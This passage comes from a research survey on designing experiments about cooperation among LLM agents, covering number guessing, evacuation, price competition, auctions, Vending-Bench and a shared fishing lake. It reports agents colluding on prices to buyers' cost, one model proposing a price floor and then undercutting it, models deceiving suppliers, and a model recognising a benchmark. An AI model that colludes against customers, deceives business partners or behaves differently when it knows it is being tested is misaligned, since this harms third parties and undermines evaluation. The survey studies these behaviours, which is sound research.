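The last row resembles what Claude 3 Sonnet did. Wu and colleagues suggest that the split between 33 and 66 was a different form of cooperation, since it produced several winners. But however a group divides between those two numbers, the average is below 66 and the target is below 44, so only the agents that picked 33 win. The agents that picked 66 get nothing, and they more likely misunderstood the game or the discussion than cooperated. The number of winners and the share of agents that picked the most popular number would have shown this directly.

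Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, use a stricter measure. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and in every round it proposes a number and gives the others a reason. A run succeeds only if the agents vote to stop while they all hold the same number, and one of them started with that number. The prompt tells them to agree, and they have no stake in which number wins, but only 41.6% of runs without saboteurs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit.

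Wu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, agreed perfectly after one round when ordered to cooperate. The two studies used different models, but their agents also spoke in a different order, and how easily a group agrees partly depends on that order. In Wu and colleagues' design, one agent can name a number and the next 23 can repeat it. Berdoz and colleagues' agents all propose at once, so two agents that each try to accommodate the other may swap numbers. They also have to recognise that they have finished and vote to stop.

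In some tasks, agents succeed by choosing differently from one another, so low variance would be a sign of failure. In Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. They could not talk, did not know the size of their group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so some agents need to adjust more than others.

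Riedl compared the agents' real choices with shuffled versions of the same data to detect coordination without relying on variance. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which choice. Another shifted each agent's choices in time, which preserved its individual pattern but broke any connection with what the others were doing. If a measure of coordination is as high on the shuffled data as on the real data, it reflects something other than the agents adjusting to one another. Groups with an ordinary prompt showed some joint structure but little useful alignment. A complementary division of effort appeared only when the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do, and that instruction is already a hint by a strict standard.

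### Escaping from a room

Wu and colleagues simulated the evacuation of 100 agents from a room of 33 by 33 cells with three exits. They told each agent in its prompt that there had been an earthquake and that it would die if it didn't escape within 50 rounds. Each agent saw its distance from each exit and the number of agents around it, chose an exit, and moved one cell at a time. A cell could hold only one agent, so crowds formed. Messages reached agents within five cells of the sender. The researchers ran each condition five times with different starting positions and reported the average number of agents that had escaped.

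| Round | No talk | Talk | Talk and a selfish persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| 15 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| 30 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 87.4 |
| 40 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| 50 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The figures are much weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that this "strongly demonstrates" the benefit of communication. Each average comes from 500 agents, so the difference of 0.2 at round 50 amounts to a single agent. The talking group was ahead at seven of the ten rounds the study reports, level at one, and behind at rounds 15 and 40. Its largest average lead was 3.8 agents, at round 30. Over the whole run, the figures imply that agents escaped about a third of a round sooner on average when they could talk.

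The researchers give no significance test for these differences, and a test would have little data because each condition has only five runs. The run is the safest unit to count because agents in the same room get in one another's way, so their escape times aren't independent. With so few runs, the most informative comparison would use the same five starting layouts in every condition and report the difference for each layout.

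A faster escape might not have been due to cooperation either. Wu and colleagues found that talking agents spread more evenly across the three exits, and they attribute this to agents sharing information. But an agent that hears about a shorter queue and joins it is acting in its own interest, and the main prompt already tells it to consider distance and crowding. Although another agent provided the information, the request for messages had already suggested sharing it.

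Researchers can separate the effect of information from that of cooperation by having the simulation give every agent the crowding level at each exit. If agents without messages then escape as quickly as agents with them, the benefit came from the information. Researchers can also check whether the agents' advice was honest. Because exits become congested, an agent that sends others to its own exit may delay its own escape, so a selfish agent would do better to send them elsewhere. In one logged message, an agent recommends the bottom exit as closer and less crowded and invites others to come along. Such advice could be a small sacrifice, but confirming that would require checking where the agent was heading and how full the exit became.

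In an emergency simulation, poor navigation can be mistaken for poor cooperation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 had a limited grasp of the room's layout, and in preliminary tests GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 either took longer routes or failed to find the exit. Newer simulations use a conventional program to move the agents, while the model makes decisions and writes messages. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) does this for a stadium with up to 13,000 agents, and *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026) does the same for an office fire. Agents in the office simulation choose to evacuate, carry on or panic, and may also have to choose whether to rescue somebody. A decision to rescue measures helping more directly than the balance between exits does, especially if stopping to help delays the rescuer.

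Wu and colleagues call their findings a proof of concept that needs testing on other models. They say they used mainly one version of GPT-4 partly because of the cost, which was about $900 for number guessing and $1,000 for the evacuation. They also say the evacuation needs more measures of cooperation and lacks real-world data for comparison.

### Talk when defection pays

Later studies have mostly moved to games with clearer payoffs. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) let agents in a four-player stag hunt send a single word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family. One word is evidently enough to remove the doubt that keeps agents from hunting the stag. But these agents had no reason to lie, since each wanted to hunt the stag if the others would.

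Talk is a harder test when an agent can profit by promising to cooperate and then defecting. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studied groups in which agents could contribute or defect. Average cooperation was 59% without communication and 92% when agents could talk in public, whether or not they could also talk in private. Most of the increase came from models that had cooperated little without communication. Grok went from 4.5% to 95%, and Gemini from 55.5% to 99.5%. Qwen reached only 62% even with every channel open, and some of its agents lied about what they would do.

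Private messages alone were far less effective, with cooperation averaging 70%. Gemini's cooperation fell to 31.5%, well below its level with no communication. In the study's explanation, private messages led to side deals and unenforceable promises, while public messages set norms that the agents followed. Testing only one kind of channel can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about talk in general. Wu and colleagues used a group discussion for number guessing and messages to nearby agents in the evacuation, so the two experiments differ in channel as well as game.

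### Checking that the messages mattered

Removing talk from a run also shortens the prompt and gives the model fewer chances to work through the problem before it acts. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tried to separate these effects. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are not binding and do not directly change anyone's payoff. Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The prompts hid the games' names, and the program delivered the messages only after both agents had written one, so neither could react to the other. Each combination of model, game, setting and communication condition had 100 pairs, a much larger sample than five or 15 runs.

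Lorè and colleagues mainly measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Talk reduced this from 63.8% to 18.9%. It also made the cooperative action more common, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game. Without talk, more than nine in ten Qwen agents switched in every round, even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice. Part of the effect of talk was therefore to break up a mechanical alternation, which is different from persuading a selfish player to cooperate.

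The researchers then replayed recorded decisions with the partner's latest message removed or replaced. For Qwen, the real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, but unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For another model, Falcon, unrelated text had as large an effect as the real message. Merely adding text to the prompt can therefore produce some of the effect that a simpler experiment would attribute to communication. When the researchers labelled the unrelated text as coming from the partner, switching increased in all four models, perhaps because an irrelevant reply is a reason to doubt the partner. Because the effect depends on how the replacement text is presented, a study that uses only one kind could be misleading.

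An even closer control keeps the whole procedure and removes only the connection between the agents. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) used this control with agents that had no message tool and no indication that other agents existed. Each of four agents received an arithmetic task and a place to store notes. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem, so each of those two agents could work out one of two numbers but needed the product of both.

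Agents running GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, saved their half to a shared store, looked at the store again, found the missing number and used it. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from only a written protocol. Both agents in the pair gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store with exactly the same commands, both were correct in 0 of 50 runs in each version. The equivalent control for a conversation would be to let agents write messages as usual but never deliver them. The agents would still think aloud, so any difference from agents whose messages were delivered would come from the messages they received.

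The same experiment shows that one ordinary sentence in a prompt can strongly affect whether agents read each other's entries. The prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting", which doesn't mention other agents. With the sentence, at least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs. Without it, this happened in 1 run of 50, in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but almost never went back. Searching the prompt for words such as "cooperate" or "share" would not have flagged the sentence, and its effect became clear only when it was removed.

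Abrahamsson and colleagues also found that their simplest measure could count accidents. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their results under the same name, and the second overwrote the first. When the first agent checked its note, it found the other agent's number, recognised it as wrong and submitted its own answer. The program correctly recorded that one agent had read another's work, but this had nothing to do with coordination. The researchers therefore also counted the runs in which both agents in a pair reached the correct joint answer, which neither could have worked out alone.

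## Designing a test with competing sellers

Unlike players in the number-guessing game, competing sellers are tempted to act against their shared interest. Two sellers earn the most together if both charge a high price, but either can earn more by charging slightly less than the other. If agents with no instruction to cooperate keep their prices high anyway, each passes up a short-term gain. Buyers then pay more, so competition regulators, as well as researchers, follow these simulations.

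### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Most designs use Bertrand competition, in which each firm sets a price and buyers then decide how much to buy from each firm. The researcher calculates two benchmark prices in advance. The equilibrium price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the cartel price, or monopoly price, is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a market that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had used to study pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

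*q*₁ = 100*A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1), where *A* = exp(8 − 4*p*) for each firm.

The 1 in the denominator stands for consumers who buy nothing. The two products differ slightly, so the firm with the higher price keeps some customers and the equilibrium price stays above cost. The formula gives these profits per period.

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
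|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (equilibrium) | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 (cartel) | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| 2.10 | 2.10 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

If a firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while its rival keeps its price unchanged, the firm's profit rises by about 7 and the rival's falls by more than 13. If both keep cutting, they end up charging 1.47 and earning 22.3 each. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

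Cooperation between the sellers harms buyers. When the firms move from the equilibrium price to the cartel price, total sales fall from about 94 units to 73. The sellers together gain about 23 per period, while the buyers lose about 39 in consumer surplus (the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid). A high cooperation score in this game therefore means that the agents benefited each other but caused a net loss overall.

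### Two ways to score collusion

The simplest score is how far the price has moved from the equilibrium price *p*ᴺ towards the cartel price *p*ᴹ:

price index = (*p* − *p*ᴺ) / (*p*ᴹ − *p*ᴺ).

The score is 0 at the equilibrium price and 1 at the cartel price. If the equilibrium price is 6 and the cartel price is 8, a price of 7 scores (7 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 0.5.

Calvano and colleagues used profits instead. Their index is (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the firms' average profit and πᴺ and πᴹ are the profits at the benchmark prices. The two indices can differ because firms may charge more than the price that maximizes their joint profit. If both firms charge 2.10, the price index is 1.4, which looks like extreme collusion. But the profit index is only 0.8, because the firms lose so many buyers that they earn less than they would at 1.92.

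A study should report both the price index and the profit index. A price index above 1 with a falling profit index suggests that the agents are overcharging by mistake. The average price may also look collusive even though one firm is charging a lot and the other is taking its customers.

### Two firms that may talk

Wu and colleagues set their benchmarks at 6 and 8 and calculated demand using Calvano and colleagues' method. Two GPT-4 agents went through the same four phases as in the other two simulations, and each saw its own sales and profit along with both firms' prices. In runs where the firms could talk, they took turns speaking three times per round. Each run ended at round 1,200, or earlier if the firms colluded for 200 rounds in a row. The researchers defined collusion as charging similar prices between the two benchmarks. They ran each setting five times.

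When the firms could not talk, prices started to climb after about 200 rounds and settled near 7 by round 400. When they could talk, they began discussing price agreements within the first 30 rounds. At first they agreed only on a range, but later they named specific prices, and prices ended up near 8. Talk doubled the score on the price index from about 0.5 to about 1.

The researchers also took the first 400 rounds of a run with messages and continued it for 200 rounds without them. Prices settled between 7 and 8. This is good evidence that messages helped hold the price at the cartel level, because the two versions shared the same history until messages were removed. It is less clear why some of the increase remained. The agents could still see hundreds of rounds of high prices, but firms in runs without messages had also reached about 7.

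In another control, where the prompt encouraged cooperation, prices rose faster and fluctuated less, and the firms signalled cooperation from their first messages. The ordinary agents took about 200 rounds to reach the cartel price. Wu and colleagues cite this delay as evidence against prior knowledge.

The stopping rule makes this design more likely to find collusion. A run ends as soon as the firms have colluded for 200 rounds, so it can't show whether the collusion would have lasted, while a run without collusion continues for up to 1,200 rounds, giving collusion more time to appear. Fish and colleagues avoid this bias by fixing the number of rounds in advance and measuring the last 50. Wu and colleagues' definition of collusion is also loose, since two firms that both charged 6.10 for 200 rounds would count as colluding.

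Wu and colleagues modelled the scenario on work with human participants. In that literature, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2023), in *How communication makes the difference between a cartel and tacit collusion*, used machine learning to analyse talk between sellers. Wu and colleagues state in a figure caption that they put planning before talk to match earlier work with people, but their written procedure lists talk first, so anyone rebuilding the simulation should check the published code. They conclude that their agents' behaviour aligns with the human findings, but they make this comparison only in words. A direct comparison would give people the same demand, number of rounds and chance to talk, then calculate the same indices for both groups.

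### How wording moved prices

Fish and colleagues did not let their agents talk to each other, so the agents could affect each other only through prices. They also did not tell the agents that the competitor was a computer program. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profit. It also wrote itself notes, called "plans and insights", which the simulation copied into its next prompt. The first version of the study appeared in January 2024 and the latest in August 2026.

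Before the main experiment, the researchers tested whether five models could find the monopoly price in a market with no competitor, running each model three times. Only GPT-4 succeeded in every run, so they used it for the rest of the study. This check is worth copying because if an agent can't find a good price on its own, we learn little from its failure to reach the equilibrium price against competitors.

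Both versions of the main prompt made long-run profit the top priority and instructed the agent to explore different strategies. The first, P1, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead mentioned aggressive options and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both count as stating only the agent's own goal in the ranking of prompts given earlier.

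In 21 runs of 300 periods with each prompt, both prompts led to prices and profits above the equilibrium level. P1 prices were much higher than P2 prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and P1 profits were close to the most that a cartel could earn. P2 mentioned that pricing below the competitor increases sales. P1 agents consistently agreed with this when the researchers asked them, so a lack of information doesn't explain their higher prices.

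Prompt wording affects behavior enough that a result from one prompt should not be treated as typical of a model. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, compared wordings in a two-product market, using Google's Gemini. Agents told to seek "efficient decision-making" had divided the products between them after two rounds. Agents told to outperform the other firm took five rounds to reach a partial division. This evidence is only suggestive, because each version ran for ten rounds and Jain and Kiran report no repetitions. The competitive prompt also changed the agents' goal as well as the tone, and an agent that wants to beat its rival may turn down a deal that benefits both.

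Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The newer model still priced well above the equilibrium. Its average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, which gives a price index of 0.71, but the profit index was only 0.43. The medians were closer, at 0.56 for price and 0.60 for profit. A few runs with very high prices would explain the gap, since they would raise the average price and lower the average profit. The researchers did not rerun P2, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording.

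### Testing for a fear of price wars

In the standard theory of collusion, sellers keep prices high because they expect a cut to start a price war, in which each undercuts the other until both lose. Fish and colleagues looked for this expectation in the agents' written plans and found that only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from P1 agents.

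To test whether the sentences in an agent's notes affected its prices, the researchers reset old runs to an early period and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence, such as a warning to avoid drastic cuts that could lead to a price war. They then compared the next price with the one the agent had originally set. Across 3,024 such tests, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

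The second set of tests matters because each replacement also erased the agent's insights, and that alone might have changed the price. The price rose in one case and fell in the other, even though both involved the same erasure, so the content of the sentence must have made a difference. But the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the equilibrium and cartel prices, so fear of price wars explains at most part of the behaviour.

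The researchers also measured how the agents reacted to each other's prices. With P1, a price 0.10 lower from one firm was associated with a price about 0.01 lower from the other in the next period, and the response faded over several periods. With P2, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme.

As measured, however, the punishment is too weak to deter a selfish seller. If one P1 firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, the measured response implies that its rival would eventually lower its own price by only about 0.05. The undercutting firm would then earn about 39 per period, compared with 34 for cooperating. The measured response is an average, so firms may react more strongly to large cuts, but runs with mixed prompts also suggest that undercutting is profitable. When one firm used P1 and the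 other P2, the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The P1 agents' caution seems to have kept prices high even though their rivals posed little threat of retaliation.

### Dividing products instead of fixing prices

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms each choose how much of two products to make. This is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and total supply sets the price. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main version, one firm's cost per unit was 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

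If each firm acts alone, theory predicts that it will make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, for a profit of about 1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and nothing else, each earns 1,800. A firm could then add 200 to its own profit by making 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival would lose 600, so a firm that respects the division gives up profit in the short run.

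The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They could see the 15 most recent rounds but could not communicate. Each of six models from 2024 and 2025 played against a copy of itself. The researchers measured market division with a concentration index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The index is 0.5 when two firms split the market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. The researchers measured harm by comparing the buyers' benefit with what it would have been at equilibrium.

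In a representative GPT-4.1 run, each firm ended up with one whole product, and buyers got about 73% of their equilibrium benefit, compared with 67% under a perfect cartel. Many of the models divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Product division and buyer benefit therefore need to be reported together. A firm that has a product to itself but still makes plenty of it gains little from the arrangement and does little harm to its customers.

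Different costs give each firm a reason to specialise even without cooperating, so Lin and colleagues also tried nearly equal and fully equal costs. When the costs were 49 and 50, GPT-4.1 agents still divided the products. Efficiency is a poor explanation for this, because a one-point cost advantage would not lead competing firms to abandon a market.

The firms never re-entered a market they had left, which the researchers attribute to an implicit understanding that the rival would retaliate. Inertia could also explain this, since an agent that drops a product and sees its profits rise may have no reason in its notes to try again. A researcher could test this by resetting the run and forcing one firm to re-enter for a single round. If the other firm responds by entering the first firm's market, retaliation is a credible explanation. *Institutional AI* (2026) replicated this market design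 to test rules for preventing collusion.

### Auctions and a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded for eight rounds. A matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents' only assigned goal was to maximise cumulative profit. The prompt explained how to send messages but not what they were for, and it allowed agents to stay silent.

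Agents running each of the 13 models used the channel to fix prices in at least some games. One seller proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round, with no undercutting. Others took turns at the best trades. Another model, o3, read the logs and rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

These percentages are better evidence of what the agents wrote than of what buyers paid. The experiment reports no equilibrium price for comparison, and o3 was one of the models it was judging. The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour. It described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and said risk checks were someone else's job, which could have discouraged the agent from considering whether a price agreement was legal.

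When the experimenters blocked messages between agents on the same side, some sellers made deals with buyers. In one game, a seller agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so they traded at 52 and shut out their competitors. Such deals hurt the other sellers and buyers, so a test has to specify whose losses it counts.

Buyers can also collude without communicating. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, with the highest bidder paying its own bid. In equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, at the auctioneer's expense, while those whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. Most of this difference came from one clause stating a fact that both groups could have worked out themselves.

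### Vending machines run by current models

The best-known tests with 2026 models simulate a business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a vending machine for a simulated year and scores it by its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which the models emailed under pseudonyms.

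Collusion has varied from one model to the next:

- In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, as Futurism reported.
- Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports.
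- In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in four games, though all three deceived their suppliers, as described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

In an interview for Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, the company's co-founder said that Claude models love to form price cartels. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was "basically clean" and won its round by charging less. The September result shows that such a generalisation can quickly become outdated.

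An episode from July shows why a researcher should record prices as well as messages. Three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). A researcher who only counted agreements would record a cartel, but the proposal worked as a trick to keep competitors' prices up. By giving up one cent per bottle, Sol could expect to take many of their customers.

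Unlike the laboratory markets, the Arena also gives agents a reason to break agreements. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published safety testing, quotes a system prompt that tells agents they are competing and threatens the less profitable ones with shutdown. Each agent therefore needs to earn more than its rivals, and two sellers who share a cartel's profits equally are no closer to beating each other, however much they earn. Cartels that form anyway are striking, but a lack of collusion in this setting doesn't mean that the same models would compete under an ordinary profit goal.

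Another problem is that a model may recognize the test. Claude Fable 5.2, running a machine on its own in the November test, identified the benchmark and recalled details of the paper describing it, including how the simulation calculates demand. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the model also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. A model that has identified the test might avoid cartels for that reason alone.

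### Choosing what the sellers know and want

Running the market without messages between sellers tests for tacit collusion, and running it with messages tests whether they form a cartel. Comparing the two in the same market, as Wu and colleagues did, shows how much communication affects collusion. Messages should be optional, and the prompt for them should not mention price or profit. Wu and colleagues' prompt mentions profit.

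**Price history.** An agent can't respond to a price cut that it can't see. Fish and colleagues show agents 100 periods of history, and Lin and colleagues show 15. Wu and colleagues list the latest 20 rounds in full and summarise older ones as histograms, up to 400 rounds back. Each histogram shows how often each price occurred in a block of 20 rounds but not in what order, so an agent can't tell from it who cut first. The agent's own notes may fill that gap, so changing the length of the history reveals little about the effect of history unless the researcher also controls the notes. In Fish and colleagues' market without a competitor, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them.

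Agents are usually told to maximise long-run profit, a goal that already favours collusion because a patient seller has more to lose from a price war. In a version of prompt P2, Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. People in laboratory markets collude less when the future counts for less, but the agents' average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and their plans mentioned price wars more often. Perhaps any mention of the future drew the agents' attention to it.

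The instruction may have failed because it didn't say how much less a later profit was worth. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gave agents a specific discount factor, a number that sets how much the next period counts compared with the current one. Patient agents raised prices by 22%, impatient agents priced competitively, and between these extremes prices rose steadily as the discount factor increased.

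Companies may also give their agents a collusive goal without writing one. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts to increase profit. The resulting prompts contained tactics such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, and the agents colluded more steadily, even in markets they had not seen before. The rewriting added instructions to cooperate that were not in the first prompt, so a reader needs both the first and final prompts to judge such a test.

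**Number and type of sellers.** Two copies of one model are the easiest case for collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, groups of three, four and five patient agents raised prices by 36%, 11% and 3%. When language-model agents faced sellers that ran a trial-and-error learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. The researchers attribute this to the program being unable to interpret the language-model agents' price signals. Real markets often have more than two sellers, running different software, so a test with two copies of one model is closer to an upper limit on collusion than a forecast.

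### Ruling out slow learning and shared habits

Two agents may charge high prices without cooperating. Their prices may still be falling toward the equilibrium, or both agents may tend to choose high or round numbers. A claim that the agents cooperated depends on ruling out these explanations. The difference may not matter much to a regulator, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that enforcement against tacit collusion targets conduct rather than cognition.

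Slow learning shows up as a trend in prices, and if prices are still falling at the end of the run, the last 50 periods don't show where they would settle. Starting some runs below the equilibrium price and others above the cartel price helps distinguish slow learning from collusion. Agents that are only learning should approach the equilibrium from both sides, while colluding agents should end up above it wherever they start.

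To test whether an agent charges high prices out of habit, the researcher can replace the other seller with a program that always charges the equilibrium price. A selfish agent gains nothing by keeping its price high against this program, so it should lower its price to match. If the agent stays at 1.80, its high price never depended on cooperation. A second test forces one seller to cut its price sharply once, then lets the agent set that seller's price again. If the other seller retaliates and then returns to the old price, that is strong evidence of collusion. If it doesn't react, that suggests the two sellers just happen to charge a lot.

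A third approach is to replace the agents. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two GPT-6-Luna agents played 30 periods in Fish and colleagues' market. The researchers counted a market as collusive once both firms had twice priced in a band from 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, to 20% above the monopoly price. Three of five markets qualified. The researchers copied each of these at the point where it qualified and continued it for ten periods with the same firms, with one firm replaced by a new one, or with both replaced.

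In the three collusive markets, the original pairs kept their prices in the band for all 30 following periods. With one fresh firm, both firms priced in the band in 9 of 30 periods, and with two fresh firms, they did so in 1 of 30. The shared history evidently mattered, which is evidence against the firms having a fixed habit of pricing in that range.

But replacing the firms did not bring back competition. Prices rose because the new agents opened above the monopoly price, near the price ceiling mentioned in their prompt. The collusive pairs had presumably also started high and come down together, and 40 periods are too few to show whether prices would have kept falling. In the other two markets, prices stayed above the monopoly price. Both would have scored above 1 on the price index, although neither met the researchers' definition of collusion.

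## Designing a test with a shared resource

Restraint among sellers harms their customers, but restraint in using a shared resource benefits everyone in the simulation, though only later. Economists call such a resource a common pool. Anyone in the group can draw on it, and whatever one member takes is no longer available to the rest. The usual example is a fishing ground, where each boat gains from a larger catch but all of them lose when the fish run out.

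### A lake that doubles every month

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which several later studies reuse. Five agents, all copies of one model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch from 0 to 100 tons. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish a ton at a time, at random, until none are left. A "mayor" then announces what each agent caught, and the agents talk freely. Whatever is left in the lake doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but describe shepherds on a pasture or factories polluting a river.

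| Monthly catch per agent | Stock at start of month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Each agent's total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72 |
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 11 tons | 90 | 70 | 30 | 39 |
| 12 tons | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 tons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If the agents take 10 tons each, they take 50 in total and the remaining 50 double, so the lake recovers fully. If they take 12 tons each, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when they empty it. Taking even 11 tons each is enough to cut the year's catch by two thirds.

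If one agent takes 11 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 each, the lake is 2 tons short the next month. If all five agents then cut back equally to refill it, each gives up 0.4 tons. The agent that overfished comes out 0.6 tons ahead but the group loses a ton, so this is a social dilemma. Taking everything is less attractive. An agent that asks for 100 tons while the others ask for 10 gets about 60 and wipes out the fish, but it would have caught as much in six months at 10 tons a month. Each agent's instructions are to optimise its income "in the long run over many months", with no final month mentioned, so even a selfish agent has a reason to preserve the fish.

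*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) provides a baseline for selfish behavior by putting simple learning programs with no language on the same lake. Programs that learned by trial and error to increase their own catch came to ask for about 48 tons each and destroyed the lake in the first month. Other programs learned only from rounds in which all five chose the same catch, so they judged each catch by what happened when everyone chose it. They settled on 10 tons each and kept the lake full, provided they explored in step. When they explored separately, their choices rarely matched and the lake lasted 5.4 months on average. The selfish programs' collapse is a useful lower baseline, but none of these programs could talk or remember who had overfished, and selfish agents that could might avoid it.

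### What the scores leave out

Piatti and colleagues score each run in several ways, because a group can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Score | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | Collapse in month 1 and in month 11 count the same |
| Survival time | Number of months before collapse | Whether the stock was already falling when the run ended |
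| Efficiency | Total catch as a share of 600 tons (50 a month for 12 months) | Who caught the fish, and whether the agents raided the lake at the end |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of the agents' total catches | Whether the agents shared the fish or scrambled for them |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainable limit | How far above the limit they were |

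Some of these gaps are large in practice. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, one set of programs survived all 12 months by catching about 2 tons each over the year. In Piatti and colleagues' lake simulation, Llama-2-70B agents scored a perfect 100 for equality but emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

The published over-usage figures also have problems. The formula divides the number of excessive catches by the number of agents times the months survived, so with five agents and one month the result must be a multiple of 20%. But the reported figure for Claude 3 Haiku on the lake is 35.71%, even though its agents emptied the lake in the first month every time. They caught about 20 tons each, so all five exceeded a fair share of the limit and the score should have been 100%. The formula as printed also compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. Bharadwaj and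 colleagues use a fifth of that limit, which makes more sense. Anyone reusing this score should recalculate it from the catches.

### Results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version, at a temperature of zero. Only five models, none of them Llama models, ever kept a resource going for 12 months. These are the survival rates of those five.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | Average |
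|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
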